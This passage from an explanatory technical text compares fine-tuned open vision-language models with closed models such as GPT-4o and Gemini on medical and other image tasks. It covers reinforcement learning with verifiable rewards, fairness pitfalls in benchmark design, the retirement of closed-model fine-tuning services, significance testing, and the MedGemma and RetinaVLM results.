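AdaMLLM's tasks also gave the higher average with the other two base models, though their lead over GPT-4o's tasks was under two points with the smallest model. Raters found AdaMLLM's answers less accurate than GPT-4V's (79.6 against 87.5) but its tasks more complex (80.5 against 49.6). The harder and more varied tasks seem to have made up for the extra mistakes. The biomedical comparisons used datasets that other teams had already made with GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap. The closed models only wrote training data and did not take the tests, so these results do not show whether AdaMLLM could match GPT-4o.

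The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, again with LLaVA-v1.6-8B. On the original biomedical captions, the full method scored 58.3 and the untuned model 44.7. Training on captions alone cut the score to 26.7, so training on domain images and text can make a model much worse if it isn't also trained to answer questions about them. Training on the synthetic tasks without the captions gave 54.2. Training on captions first and tasks afterwards, as LLaVA's developers had done, gave 54.9, even when the second stage reused the captions.

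Without the filter, the score was 31.2 with short answers and 44.4 with longer ones, but these versions also lacked the combined answers, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. Training on general tasks instead of biomedical ones gave a score of 49.8. More than a third of the total gain therefore came from practice at answering in this format, although the general data included some questions from one of the biomedical collections.

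Later teams still have a model write the training tasks but have changed much of the rest. *MMVistaReason* (2026) describes a shift from collecting more data towards selecting it by the quality of the reasoning and the difficulty of the question. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) generates tasks for specialised text fields without source documents, example tasks or human supervision. In *VISA* (2026), the open Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 15,000 image tasks, each with a way to check whether an answer meets the request. The researchers used these tasks to train a smaller model, partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning, which relies on such checks.

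### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

So far the model has learned by imitating written answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers of its own to a question about an image, and a program checks and scores each one. *HopChain* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an answer gets 1 if it is equivalent to the correct one and 0 if not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the score comes from a separate model trained on people's preferences.

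The software then compares each answer with the others in its group. *MIRL* (2026) gives the calculation as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the score of answer i, μ the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. The result, Aᵢ, is called the advantage. Suppose the model grades the same eye photograph eight times and is right twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers, including the reasoning, and lowers it for the wrong ones. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This way of comparing answers within a group is called GRPO, and *Visual-RFT++* (2026) notes that it avoids the extra model that older methods need to estimate how good an answer is.

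If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that photograph. The method therefore works best on questions the model sometimes gets right, while imitation can teach an answer the model would never have produced.

Jeddi and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on small medical images. They measured how often a model's most likely answer was right, and how often at least one of 16 sampled answers was right. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the first rate towards the second. It helped most on the training task and closely related ones, such as the same organs seen from another angle, and did little when the type of image changed. The researchers recommend supervised tuning until the 16-sample rate is high enough, then reinforcement learning.

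The 16-sample figure can be high by chance on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. A high figure may show only that the model varies its answers, so a team should compare it with the figure for random guessing.

Jeddi and colleagues followed their own advice and applied reinforcement learning, with 8,000 medical multiple-choice questions, to OctoMed, which had already had extensive supervised tuning. OctoMed's average over six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. Its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on the image questions of MedXpertQA, a specialist exam on which MedGemma had also scored poorly.

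Reinforcement learning is the better choice when a program can check the final answer, the model already gets it right some of the time, and nobody has written out good reasoning to imitate. The last condition is common because many specialised datasets have labels but no explanations. Reinforcement learning also works with very small LoRA additions. Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems with LoRA at rank 1. Its explanation is that the model learns little from each answer, because a score of right or wrong carries about one bit of information, however long the answer is.

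A single score also cannot distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess. If the model misreads a haemorrhage as a shadow but still correctly answers "moderate", training reinforces the misreading too. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a second model to look for visual errors in the reasoning, so that training can penalise the tokens containing them separately.

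Other tasks have no single answer to check. A radiology report can identify a fracture correctly but give the wrong location and omit the lungs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer to such tasks against a list of criteria. For criteria with definite answers, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and a program checks it. Another language model judges the remaining criteria. This judge can be wrong, which brings back some of the uncertainty that automatic checking was meant to remove.

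## What makes a comparison between open and closed models fair

A fine-tuned open model matches a closed one if fine-tuning raises its score by at least the original gap between them. The scores of the base, fine-tuned and closed models all depend on choices the researchers make, such as how much help the closed model gets and where the test images come from, and these choices can determine which model scores higher.

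The share of the gap that fine-tuning closed, calculated as the gain divided by the original gap, is a useful measure when the gap is large but not when it is near zero. On the specialist exam MedXpertQA, MedGemma closed 11% of its 29-point gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a fair summary of a small improvement. On the general image questions described earlier, however, Qwen3-VL-8B trailed GPT-4o by three questions out of 2,000. If fine-tuning had added 40 correct answers, or two points, it would have closed more than 1,300% of the gap.

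The share of the gap closed is even more confusing when the open model starts ahead. Qwen3.6-27B led GPT-4o by 6.4 points on medical images before any tuning, so its starting gap was −6.4. A gain of 3.2 points would count as closing −50% of that gap, and a loss of 3.2 points as closing 50%. Publishing the closed model's score and the open model's scores before and after tuning is safer, because readers can then calculate the differences themselves.

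A very low base score can also make training look more effective than it was. The untuned Gemma 3, for example, did worse than random guessing on the eye photographs. It was probably making a systematic mistake, such as favouring a rare grade, which a little training may be enough to correct. The tuned model still matched the closed one, but part of its gain may have little to do with learning about eyes.

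### The usual comparison

Researchers usually fine-tune an open model on one part of a dataset, then test it on the rest against a closed model that gets only a prompt. MedGemma outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on eye photographs in a comparison like this.

The design is useful to a buyer, such as a clinic, that wants to know whether a tuned open model or a closed service works better today and has no reason to care that one of them had more training. But the result does not show which model has more potential, because the open model has seen thousands of labelled examples and the closed one has seen only a few sentences of instructions. The difference in their scores therefore reflects both the quality of the models and the value of the examples.

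Even a buyer should want the closed model tested beyond zero-shot, because putting a few labelled examples in the prompt takes little work. In *Illusion of competence*, Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in cytology, the diagnosis of disease from individual cells. They first gave each model an image and a list of possible answers, then repeated the test with a description and one labelled example image of each class in the prompt. The table gives weighted F1, which resembles the macro F1 used for MedGemma's chest X-rays but gives larger classes more weight. A perfect score is 1.

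| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cell types | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Bone marrow cell types | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Cervical cell types | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Features of white blood cells | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

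The examples raised all of these scores. On blood cells, 11 example images more than doubled Gemini's score, so a paper that reported only the zero-shot result would have made Gemini look much easier to beat. The scores on bone marrow and cervical cells stayed low, however. Examples also do not help every model. With them, the open Llama-3.2 fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on blood cells, and DeepSeek-VL2 produced strings of numbers and letters. The fairest rule is probably to let each model use the prompt that suits it best, provided the researchers choose it using validation images rather than test images.

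Another option is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of reference material and adds the most relevant items to the prompt. A model grading a crop disease could receive a page from a plant-pathology manual or a few labelled photographs of similar leaves. In *SimpleVQA*, supplying the basic fact behind each question helped the open model more than it helped GPT-4o, and put the open model slightly ahead. Real retrieval would probably help less, because it would sometimes find the wrong fact. But the result shows why both models should get the retrieved material, because if only one does, the test partly measures the search software.

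The most demanding comparison is with a closed model fine-tuned on the same examples as the open one, with similar care over the settings. Few researchers have done this with images, and it is becoming harder.

### What fine-tuning does for a closed model

OpenAI started letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o on text in August 2024, at $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). It added fine-tuning on images that October. The customer uploads pairs of requests and answers, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model. The customer pays to use that copy but never receives its weights.

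OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), reported results from a few partner companies. Grab, a ride and delivery company in Southeast Asia, used 100 examples to train GPT-4o to read street images for its maps. The model's accuracy improved by 20% at counting lanes and by 13% at locating speed-limit signs. Automat, which builds software that operates other software, trained GPT-4o to find buttons and menus on a screen, and its agent's success rate rose from 16.60% to 61.67%.

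These figures show that fine-tuning can help a closed model a lot, but not how much it helps on average. OpenAI chose the examples to advertise a new product. It does not give Grab's starting scores or test size, or make clear whether the 20% is in percentage points or relative to the untuned model's score. The tasks also need little specialist knowledge.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to identify dog breeds in *A Developer’s Guide to Fine-Tuning GPT-4o for Image Classification* (2025). It trained the model on 4,800 photographs, 40 for each of 120 breeds, and tested it on 600 others. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 73.67% to 82.67% and cost $152. An untuned open model, VILA-7B, scored 78.3% on dog breeds in an experiment described earlier, but that score can't be compared with untuned GPT-4o's because VILA-7B chose from only four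 breeds, while GPT-4o chose from 120.

The cytology study is the most informative of the three because Kukuljan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a specialist task and compared it with an open model trained on the same images. From a public set of 17,092 blood-cell images with 11 labels, they used up to 200 images per label for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o seven times through OpenAI's service, with between 1 and 200 images per label.

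The researchers compared it with DinoBloom, an open vision model with only 22 million weights. DinoBloom's developers had trained it on more than 380,000 images of white blood cells, though not on this collection. DinoBloom turns an image into a vector and cannot answer questions, so the researchers trained a small classifier on top of it to pick one of the 11 labels.

| Training images per label | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | DinoBloom with classifier |
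|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning more than tripled GPT-4o's score, from 0.22 to 0.74, after which extra images made little difference. DinoBloom still did better at every training size, and with 10 images per label it scored higher than GPT-4o did with 100. DinoBloom's earlier exposure to blood cells seems to explain only part of its advantage, because a classifier built on DINOv2, a general vision model with no medical training, also beat GPT-4o on this test.

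The study does not show whether an open vision-language model can match a fine-tuned GPT-4o, because the researchers did not fine-tune GPT-4o. DinoBloom with a classifier can only name a cell, whereas GPT-4o can also explain its choice. A specialist rated GPT-4o's explanations excellent or nearly so when it had named the cell correctly, but rated 30% of those for misidentified cells poor or misleading. These tended to describe a textbook example of the wrong cell type instead of the cell in the picture.

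The results show how much a claimed match depends on the help the closed model received. If a team fine-tuned an open vision-language model on these images and it scored 0.60, it would easily beat GPT-4o with a plain prompt (0.22) or with examples (0.36). It would be about level with Gemini 2.0 Flash with examples (0.59) and clearly worse than fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.74). The team could truthfully report that its model "outperforms GPT-4o" or that it doesn't, depending on which GPT-4o score it used.

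### When the training service is the weak point

A fine-tuned closed model can also do badly because of the service that trained it. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this with text alone. They used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to train five models on facts that could not have been in their original training data, such as news from September 2024 and details of invented people, and on changes to facts the models had already learned, such as revised medical guidelines. They then asked the models about the same facts in different words or in a new setting.

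On average, the five models answered 37% of the reworded questions about new facts correctly and 19% of those about changed facts, but results differed greatly between the two companies' models. OpenAI's three models memorised nearly all the new question-and-answer pairs and averaged about 61% on reworded versions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash could repeat no more than 6% of the new pairs, even after 30 passes through the training data.

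A poor score from a tuned closed model may reflect the tuning service and its settings more than the model's potential. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was probably capable of learning 150 short answers. The researchers suspected that Google's tuning method was too weak to overcome the model's earlier training, which had taught it to refuse questions about people it did not recognise. They also kept the default settings, except for the number of passes through the training data.

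Customers have few ways to fix this. OpenAI let them adjust the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, and Google also let them choose the size of the added matrices. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that the company's service uses LoRA, but it lists no settings for the rank, the layers to adapt or whether to train the vision encoder. A team with an open model controls all of these, and in the experiments described earlier, the choice of which part to train changed scores by many points. So even when both models are fine-tuned on the same images, the open one is usually tuned more carefully.

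### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting jobs from everyone else.

A fine-tuned OpenAI model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide names only one model for training with images, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a copy on the last permitted day will be able to use it for little more than a week. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but OpenAI does not promise this.

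Microsoft is keeping its version of the service open for longer. According to a February post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), the extension was only for those who became fine-tuning customers for these models by 31 March. Microsoft has since postponed the end dates, so existing customers can train GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until 1 October 2027. Both dates are about two weeks later for GPT-4.1, the only other closed model that Microsoft's guide lists for training with images. New customers lost access when Microsoft retired the underlying models, which it had scheduled for October 2026.

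Newer models have not added options for fine-tuning on images. Microsoft opened reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to selected customers in May 2026, but its guide lists GPT-5 for text only. The open models that customers can train through the same service, including Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-20b, are also text-only there. Google was selling fine-tuning of its Gemini 1.5 models in 2024, when Wu, Wu and Zou ran their tests.

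The fairest comparison with OpenAI's models is possible only for versions from 2024 and 2025, and only for teams that already had access. Nobody can fine-tune GPT-6 Astra through these services to test how well it would grade retinas. Once GPT-4o is shut down, Kukuljan and colleagues will also be unable to test their fine-tuned version on a new set of blood cells.

If no one sells a fine-tuned version of the newest closed model, a clinic is choosing between a tuned open model and a prompted closed one, so the usual comparison between the two becomes more useful to buyers. But the clinic can still put examples or retrieved material in the prompt, so researchers have no good reason to leave those out of the comparison.

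### Tests that favour the tuned model

An in-distribution test favours the fine-tuned model, partly because the same people labelled the training and test images. Cells change gradually as they mature, so two laboratories may draw the boundary between neighbouring cell types in different places. A model trained on one laboratory's labels can learn where that laboratory draws the boundary, while a closed model given only a prompt has to guess.

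Kukuljan and colleagues measured this by testing the same models on blood cells from a different source, the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. Untuned GPT-4o scored 0.19, close to its earlier 0.22, which suggests the new images were not much harder in themselves. But fine-tuned GPT-4o fell from about 0.74 to 0.50, and DinoBloom from about 0.87 to 0.54. DinoBloom's lead over untuned GPT-4o shrank from about 0.65 to 0.35, so nearly half of it depended on the test images coming from the training source. Its lead over fine-tuned GPT-4o shrank from 0.13 to 0.04.

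A hospital that will use a model only on its own scans may accept test images from the same source as the training images. Even then, the researchers need to keep each patient's images entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise the model may get credit for recognising a patient it has already seen.

Captioning and report-writing tasks can also favour the tuned model, because researchers often score a written answer by how many words or phrases it shares with a reference answer. If a radiologist's reference report says "no focal consolidation", meaning that no patch of the lung has filled with fluid or other material, the answer "focal consolidation" shares two of the three words but means the opposite, while "the lungs are clear" shares none and could be acceptable. A model fine-tuned on reports from one hospital learns that hospital's stock phrases and gets a high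 score partly for style. The captioning test that inflated AdaMLLM's remote-sensing average is an example.

Researchers can reduce this advantage by showing the closed model a few reference answers so it can copy their style. Scoring the facts separately is better still, for example by checking whether each report mentions the right findings in the right place.

### Labels and questions written by a model

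Labelling thousands of images takes experts a long time, so researchers often use faster methods. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes several. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection of 112,120 X-rays, were extracted automatically from keywords in the radiologists' reports, and later researchers found many errors in them. To build CheX-GPT, researchers had GPT-4 label X-ray reports and then trained a smaller model on those labels.

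Imperfect labels are often good enough for training, but they distort test scores. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is always right will score only 90%. A model fine-tuned on labels from the same source can score higher despite being less accurate, because it can learn to make the same mistakes if they follow a pattern.

If a closed model wrote the test labels, the bias could favour either side. The closed model may score well because its answers match its own labels, and an open model trained on those answers may score well because it has learned to imitate them. Either way, the test measures agreement with the closed model, and an open model would lose points for being right where the closed model was wrong. Expert labels therefore matter most in the test set. In CheXpert, for example, the training labels were extracted automatically, but radiologists labelled a separate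 test set of 500 studies by hand.

Using a model to select the questions can also distort the starting gap. Wu, Wu and Zou had GPT-4o write questions about news stories, then removed those it could already answer. This suited their aim of finding facts new to the models. But in a comparison of untuned models, the same filter would push GPT-4o's score to around zero and make almost any rival look good. A fairer test would remove questions that any of the competing models could answer, or use a separate model to choose the questions.

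### Questions that do not need the image

Some questions about images can be answered from the text alone. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* (Nakao, Miki and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, on 108 exam questions with and without their images. GPT-4V got 73 right (68%) with the images and 78 right (72%) without them.

Most of the questions described a patient's history and test results, and GPT-4V could often answer correctly from those. On the ten questions with little text, it got three right with the images and two without. Nakao and colleagues also read GPT-4V's responses to the seven questions it answered correctly only when it had the image. It had interpreted the image correctly and used it as a critical clue in just two of them.

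GPT-4V is an old model, and the researchers ran each question only once, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful. If a paper reports that a tuned open model matches a closed one on a medical exam, the matching scores may reflect medical knowledge and reasoning from text rather than the ability to interpret images. Running both models again without the images would show how much of each score depends on them.

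Testing without the images is just as useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If a model gains ten points with the images and nine without them, it has mostly learned something about the questions, such as which answers are common. A model can rely on common answers even when the question contains no clues. On the blood-cell test, untuned GPT-4o assigned most cells to two types, lymphocytes and segmented neutrophils. Together these make up more than 75% of white blood cells, but the test had similar numbers of every type.

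### Whether the lead could be chance

Even if a comparison avoids all these problems, a model's slight lead may still be due to the particular questions in the test. When two models answer the same questions, the standard way to check is McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong, because those questions cannot show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each should get about half of the remaining questions right.

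Here is an invented example. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A alone is right on 110 of them and model B alone is right on 95, so A leads by 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is

(110 − 95)² / (110 + 95) = 225 / 205 = 1.10

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. In other words, if the models were equally good, a lead at least this large for one or the other would turn up about 29% of the time. The lead may be noise.

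The same lead can be much stronger evidence if the models disagree less often. If A alone were right on 25 questions and B alone on 10, A would still lead by 1.5 points, but the statistic would be 225 / 35 = 6.43 and the p-value about 0.01. The overall scores are not enough to run the test, so researchers need to publish each model's answer to each question, or at least the number of questions that each model alone got right.

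Sometimes the overall scores alone can show whether a difference is likely to be chance. In Microsoft's dog-breed test, GPT-4o got 442 of the 600 photographs right before fine-tuning and 496 after. The evidence for an improvement would be weakest if the two versions never got the same photograph wrong. In that case, only the tuned version would be right on 158 photographs, and only the untuned version on 104. Even then, the test statistic would be 11.1 and the p-value below 0.001, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

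When there are few disagreements, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. GPT-4V answered 7 questions correctly only with the image and 12 only without it. A fair coin tossed 19 times would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time, which matches the p-value of 0.36 that Nakao and colleagues report. Their results do not show that the images made GPT-4V worse.

A high p-value also does not show that two models match, because a test with few questions will rarely find a significant difference, even between models that are far apart. A confidence interval is more informative. In the invented example, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −1.3 to 4.3 points. If a team had decided beforehand that a match meant being no more than three points behind, it could say that A matches B, but not yet that B matches A, because A might be as much as 4.3 points better.

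McNemar's test applies only when each answer is either right or wrong. For a score such as weighted F1, researchers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of images from the test set and recalculates both models' scores on it. Kukuljan and colleagues did this 20,000 times and found that, at every training size, DinoBloom's lead over fine-tuned GPT-4o on the original source was very unlikely to be due to chance.

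Both methods treat the trained model as fixed, but fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order can produce a slightly better or worse one. When the lead is only a point or two, a team would need to repeat the training several times to tell whether its fine-tuning method beats the closed model or it just had a lucky run.

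## Evidence from medical images

Training on medical data has put open models ahead of closed ones at classifying several kinds of image, including tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Closed models remain far ahead on specialist exam questions. Most of the detailed evidence concerns MedGemma, and its developers at Google ran the comparisons themselves. Newer closed models have since reduced or erased many of MedGemma's leads.

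### How Google trained MedGemma

Google's team first trained the vision encoder on a mixture that was only 2% medical images, according to Sellergren and colleagues. The rest was general material that helped the encoder keep its existing abilities. The medical collections ranged from 450 radiology examples to 32.5 million tissue patches, so the encoder could easily memorise the small ones. To prevent this, the team did a trial run and tracked accuracy on each type of validation image. For the next run, they used fewer examples of any type whose accuracy had peaked early and doubled the weight of any type whose accuracy was still rising at the end. They repeated this until accuracy on every type peaked near the end of training.

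Google then trained the language model to interpret the changed encoder's vectors. Medical data made up about 12% of the training data in this stage, and the model went through it about five times. The next stage was distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible next tokens. The medical material added here was text only and included 200,000 exam-style questions generated by Gemini. Finally, Google used reinforcement learning on medical images because it had found that this generalised better than training the model to imitate written answers.

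The tests on tissue, skin and retinas were in-distribution, while CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MedXpertQA were out-of-distribution. The in-distribution datasets are private, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

### Large gains in recognition, small gains on exam questions

The table shows the results for the 27-billion-parameter models. The X-ray rows give macro F1 and the others give accuracy, both in per cent.

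| Test | Source used in training | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Starting gap | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | yes | 42.2 | 71.6 | 42.7 | 0.5 | 29.4 |
| Retinas | yes | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 | 7.4 | 55.0 |
| X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (original labels) | yes | 25.0 | 40.2 | 31.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| X-rays, CheXpert | no | 26.2 | 49.9 | 37.0 | 10.8 | 23.7 |
| X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | no | 31.4 | 45.3 | 39.2 | 7.8 | 13.9 |
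| Skin conditions | yes | 66.9 | 71.7 | 81.0 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| MedXpertQA, with images | no | 29.8 | 33.0 | 58.9 | 29.1 | 3.2 |

On tissue slides, Gemma 3 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro before medical training. Training it into MedGemma raised its score by 29.4 points, putting it nearly that far ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MedXpertQA, the training added only 64 correct answers out of 2,000, and OpenAI's o3 scored 67.5%, more than twice MedGemma's score.

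MedGemma's results relative to Gemini's seem to depend more on Gemini's own ability at each task than on whether the test images came from a training source. MedGemma beat Gemini on both out-of-distribution X-ray collections but lost on skin images, even though it had trained on images from the same source. Its largest lead was on retinal images, where Gemini did little better than guessing.

MedGemma also outscored OpenAI's o3 on X-rays. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives o3's scores as 40.9 on CheXpert and 32.0 on ChestX-ray14, both lower than MedGemma's. However, Google only prompted the closed models and gave them no labelled examples. In the cytology study, adding such examples to the prompt often raised closed models' scores considerably, and it might have done so here.

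Gaps in the training labels may partly explain the skin result. The test covers 136 skin conditions, but only 79 of them match labels in MedGemma's training data. About a fifth of the test patients had one of the other 57. The vision encoder, which is the same in the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models, may also limit performance. Before medical training, the larger Gemma 3 led the smaller one by 14 points on skin, but afterwards the two were level.

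### What MedXpertQA tests

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed MedXpertQA to be harder than existing medical benchmarks. They collected questions from American medical licensing exams, 17 specialty board exams, radiology exams and the image challenges of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A typical question with images describes a patient, often with test results, and asks for a diagnosis or a treatment. These questions are about ten times as long as those in VQA-RAD, an older radiology benchmark.

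The researchers then removed easy questions. They used eight AI models as a filter. The weaker models tried each question four times, and the researchers dropped it if any of them was right every time. For most questions, the researchers also knew how often people had chosen each option. They measured difficulty with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

where N is the number of options, yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of people who chose option i. Suppose a question has five options, 60% of people choose the right one, and 10% choose each of the others. The score is 0.04. If only 20% are right, 50% choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly, the score is 0.184. The researchers discarded questions with low scores, set a higher bar for those that experts had rated as difficult, and had two closed models reword what was left so that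 models could not rely on having memorised it. Licensed doctors then checked the questions. Of 10,868 questions with images, 2,005 remained, each with five options.

MedGemma's 33.0% is therefore only 13 points better than guessing. Weak vision can't be the only reason it trails the closed models, because it also trails them on the part of MedXpertQA without images. Gemma 3 scored 15.7% on that part, a text-only version of MedGemma 25.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.1% and o3 54.6%. MedGemma's 10-point gain over Gemma 3 may come partly from test-time scaling, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Google says MedGemma used it for these text exams but doesn't say that Gemma 3 did.

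### MedGemma and GPT-4o on text exams

Google's published comparisons between MedGemma and GPT-4o cover text only. In the paper by Sellergren and colleagues, GPT-4o outscored the text-only MedGemma by 91.0% to 86.2% on MedQA, a medical licensing exam, by 76.0% to 72.4% on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian entrance exams, and by 78.4% to 76.2% on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. GPT-4o also led on six of the seven medical subjects from MMLU, a broad general-knowledge test. MedGemma led by 84% to 80% on AfriMed-QA, a difference of one answer on a test of 25 questions.

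A year earlier, the *MedGemma Technical Report* of July 2025 put MedGemma ahead of GPT-4o on MedQA, with 87.7% against 86.5%. Gemma 3 scored 74.9% in both publications, but GPT-4o's lead over it grew from 11.6 points in the first to 16.1 in the second, while MedGemma's gain from tuning fell from 12.8 points to 11.3. The same developers' results therefore support a claim that MedGemma matched GPT-4o on this exam in 2025, but not in 2026. A different prompt or a different version of GPT-4o could explain the change.

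### Further tuning with few examples

The *MedGemma Technical Report* shows that fine-tuning brought the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model close to specialist models on two medical imaging tasks. The model had already been trained on tissue images, but its weighted F1 was only 32.8 out of 100 on CRC100k, a set of colon-tissue images it had never seen. After fine-tuning on CRC100k's training images, it scored 94.5, compared with 97.3 for Virchow, a specialist pathology model. Fine-tuning also raised its F1 for detecting a collapsed lung on X-rays from 59.7 to 71.5, compared with 72.5 for the best specialist model. The report does not include any closed models in this comparison.

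A hospital may have far fewer labelled images than these collections. Sellergren and colleagues therefore used LoRA to fine-tune both MedGemma and Gemma 3 on colon tissue, collapsed lungs and skin lesions, using either all the training images or a tenth of them. MedGemma generally did better, and its advantage was clearest with a tenth of the data.

On the lung task, Gemma 3 learned only to give the more common answer for every X-ray. Ordinary accuracy can hide this failure. If 80% of patients have healthy lungs, a model that always answers "healthy" is right 80% of the time but never finds a collapsed lung. Sellergren and colleagues instead used balanced accuracy, which for a yes-or-no task is the average of the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, which is why *Aggregate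 Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses it.

### A specialist curriculum for one eye disease

Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*. They had doctors decide what a model should learn about a single disease, age-related macular degeneration, which is the leading cause of blindness in older people. Their model, RetinaVLM, reads OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. They connected an encoder trained on OCT scans to Meta's open Llama 3 language model and trained only the projector between them, which has about 8 million weights. They did not start from an existing vision-language model, so there is no starting gap to calculate.

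Ophthalmologists first listed what a model would need to know to describe a scan, stage the disease and decide how urgently a patient should see a specialist. The first part of the curriculum taught the model to recognise signs of disease. Software sorted 41,926 scans into 40 groups of similar images. Senior ophthalmologists looked at 20 scans from each group and labelled the whole group with the features those scans shared. An open language model turned these labels and the patients' records into 408,545 questions and answers.

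For the second part, two ophthalmologists wrote full reports on just 330 of the scans, explaining how the visible signs indicated a stage of the disease. As with AdaMLLM's biomedical data, a model wrote the training questions. GPT-4o, the closed model that RetinaVLM would later be compared with, produced 71,165 questions and answers from the reports and guidelines.

The researchers compared RetinaVLM with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and with junior ophthalmologists. The junior ophthalmologists' referral score can be calculated from their published error rates.

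| Task | RetinaVLM | GPT-4o | Junior ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging the disease, 276 scans (F1) | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Finding patients who need urgent treatment, 95 patients (F1) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Reports that senior ophthalmologists judged correct, out of 28 | 18 | 4 | 25 |

GPT-4o's staging score was barely better than the 0.27 a model would get by always choosing the most common of the six stages. The open medical models LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo did even worse. Both had been trained on broad collections of medical images that included some OCT scans. Med-Flamingo identified none of the 29 patients who needed urgent treatment. RetinaVLM identified 23 of them, but 17 of the 40 patients it marked as needing urgent treatment did not need it.

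The comparison was reasonably fair to GPT-4o. It received larger images than RetinaVLM did, and the researchers tested their prompts on all the models. The senior ophthalmologists did not know who or what had written each report. However, GPT-4o got no labelled examples. The referral patients were new and had not yet been treated for the disease, but they came from the same hospital as the training scans, so this was not a full out-of-distribution test.

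The junior ophthalmologists' scores are probably too high. Two of them graded each staging scan, and any grade they agreed on was counted as correct. The senior ophthalmologists stepped in only when the two disagreed.

The 330 expert reports seem to account for most of RetinaVLM's advantage over GPT-4o in staging disease. After the first part of the curriculum, RetinaVLM scored 0.33 on staging, close to GPT-4o's score. The second part, which used the reports, raised this to 0.63 but also doubled the number of training steps, so the reports may not explain the whole gain. When Holland and colleagues asked about one sign of disease at a time, GPT-4o and the fully trained RetinaVLM did about equally well overall. This suggests that the curriculum mainly taught RetinaVLM to combine the signs into a stage.

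### Whether tuned general models catch up with medical ones

A hospital with some labelled images could also fine-tune a general open model instead of a medical one. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, compared the two options using a benchmark called MedVLMBench. It covers 18 models and 12 public datasets, and its current version includes 96 evaluations on diagnosis and 104 on question answering. The researchers mostly compared related models, such as Gemma 3 with MedGemma, and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med.

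For diagnosis, they used models that match images with text, froze them and trained a simple classifier on their image vectors. For question answering, they used vision-language models and trained the projector and LoRA additions to the language model. To estimate the average difference between general and medical models, they fitted

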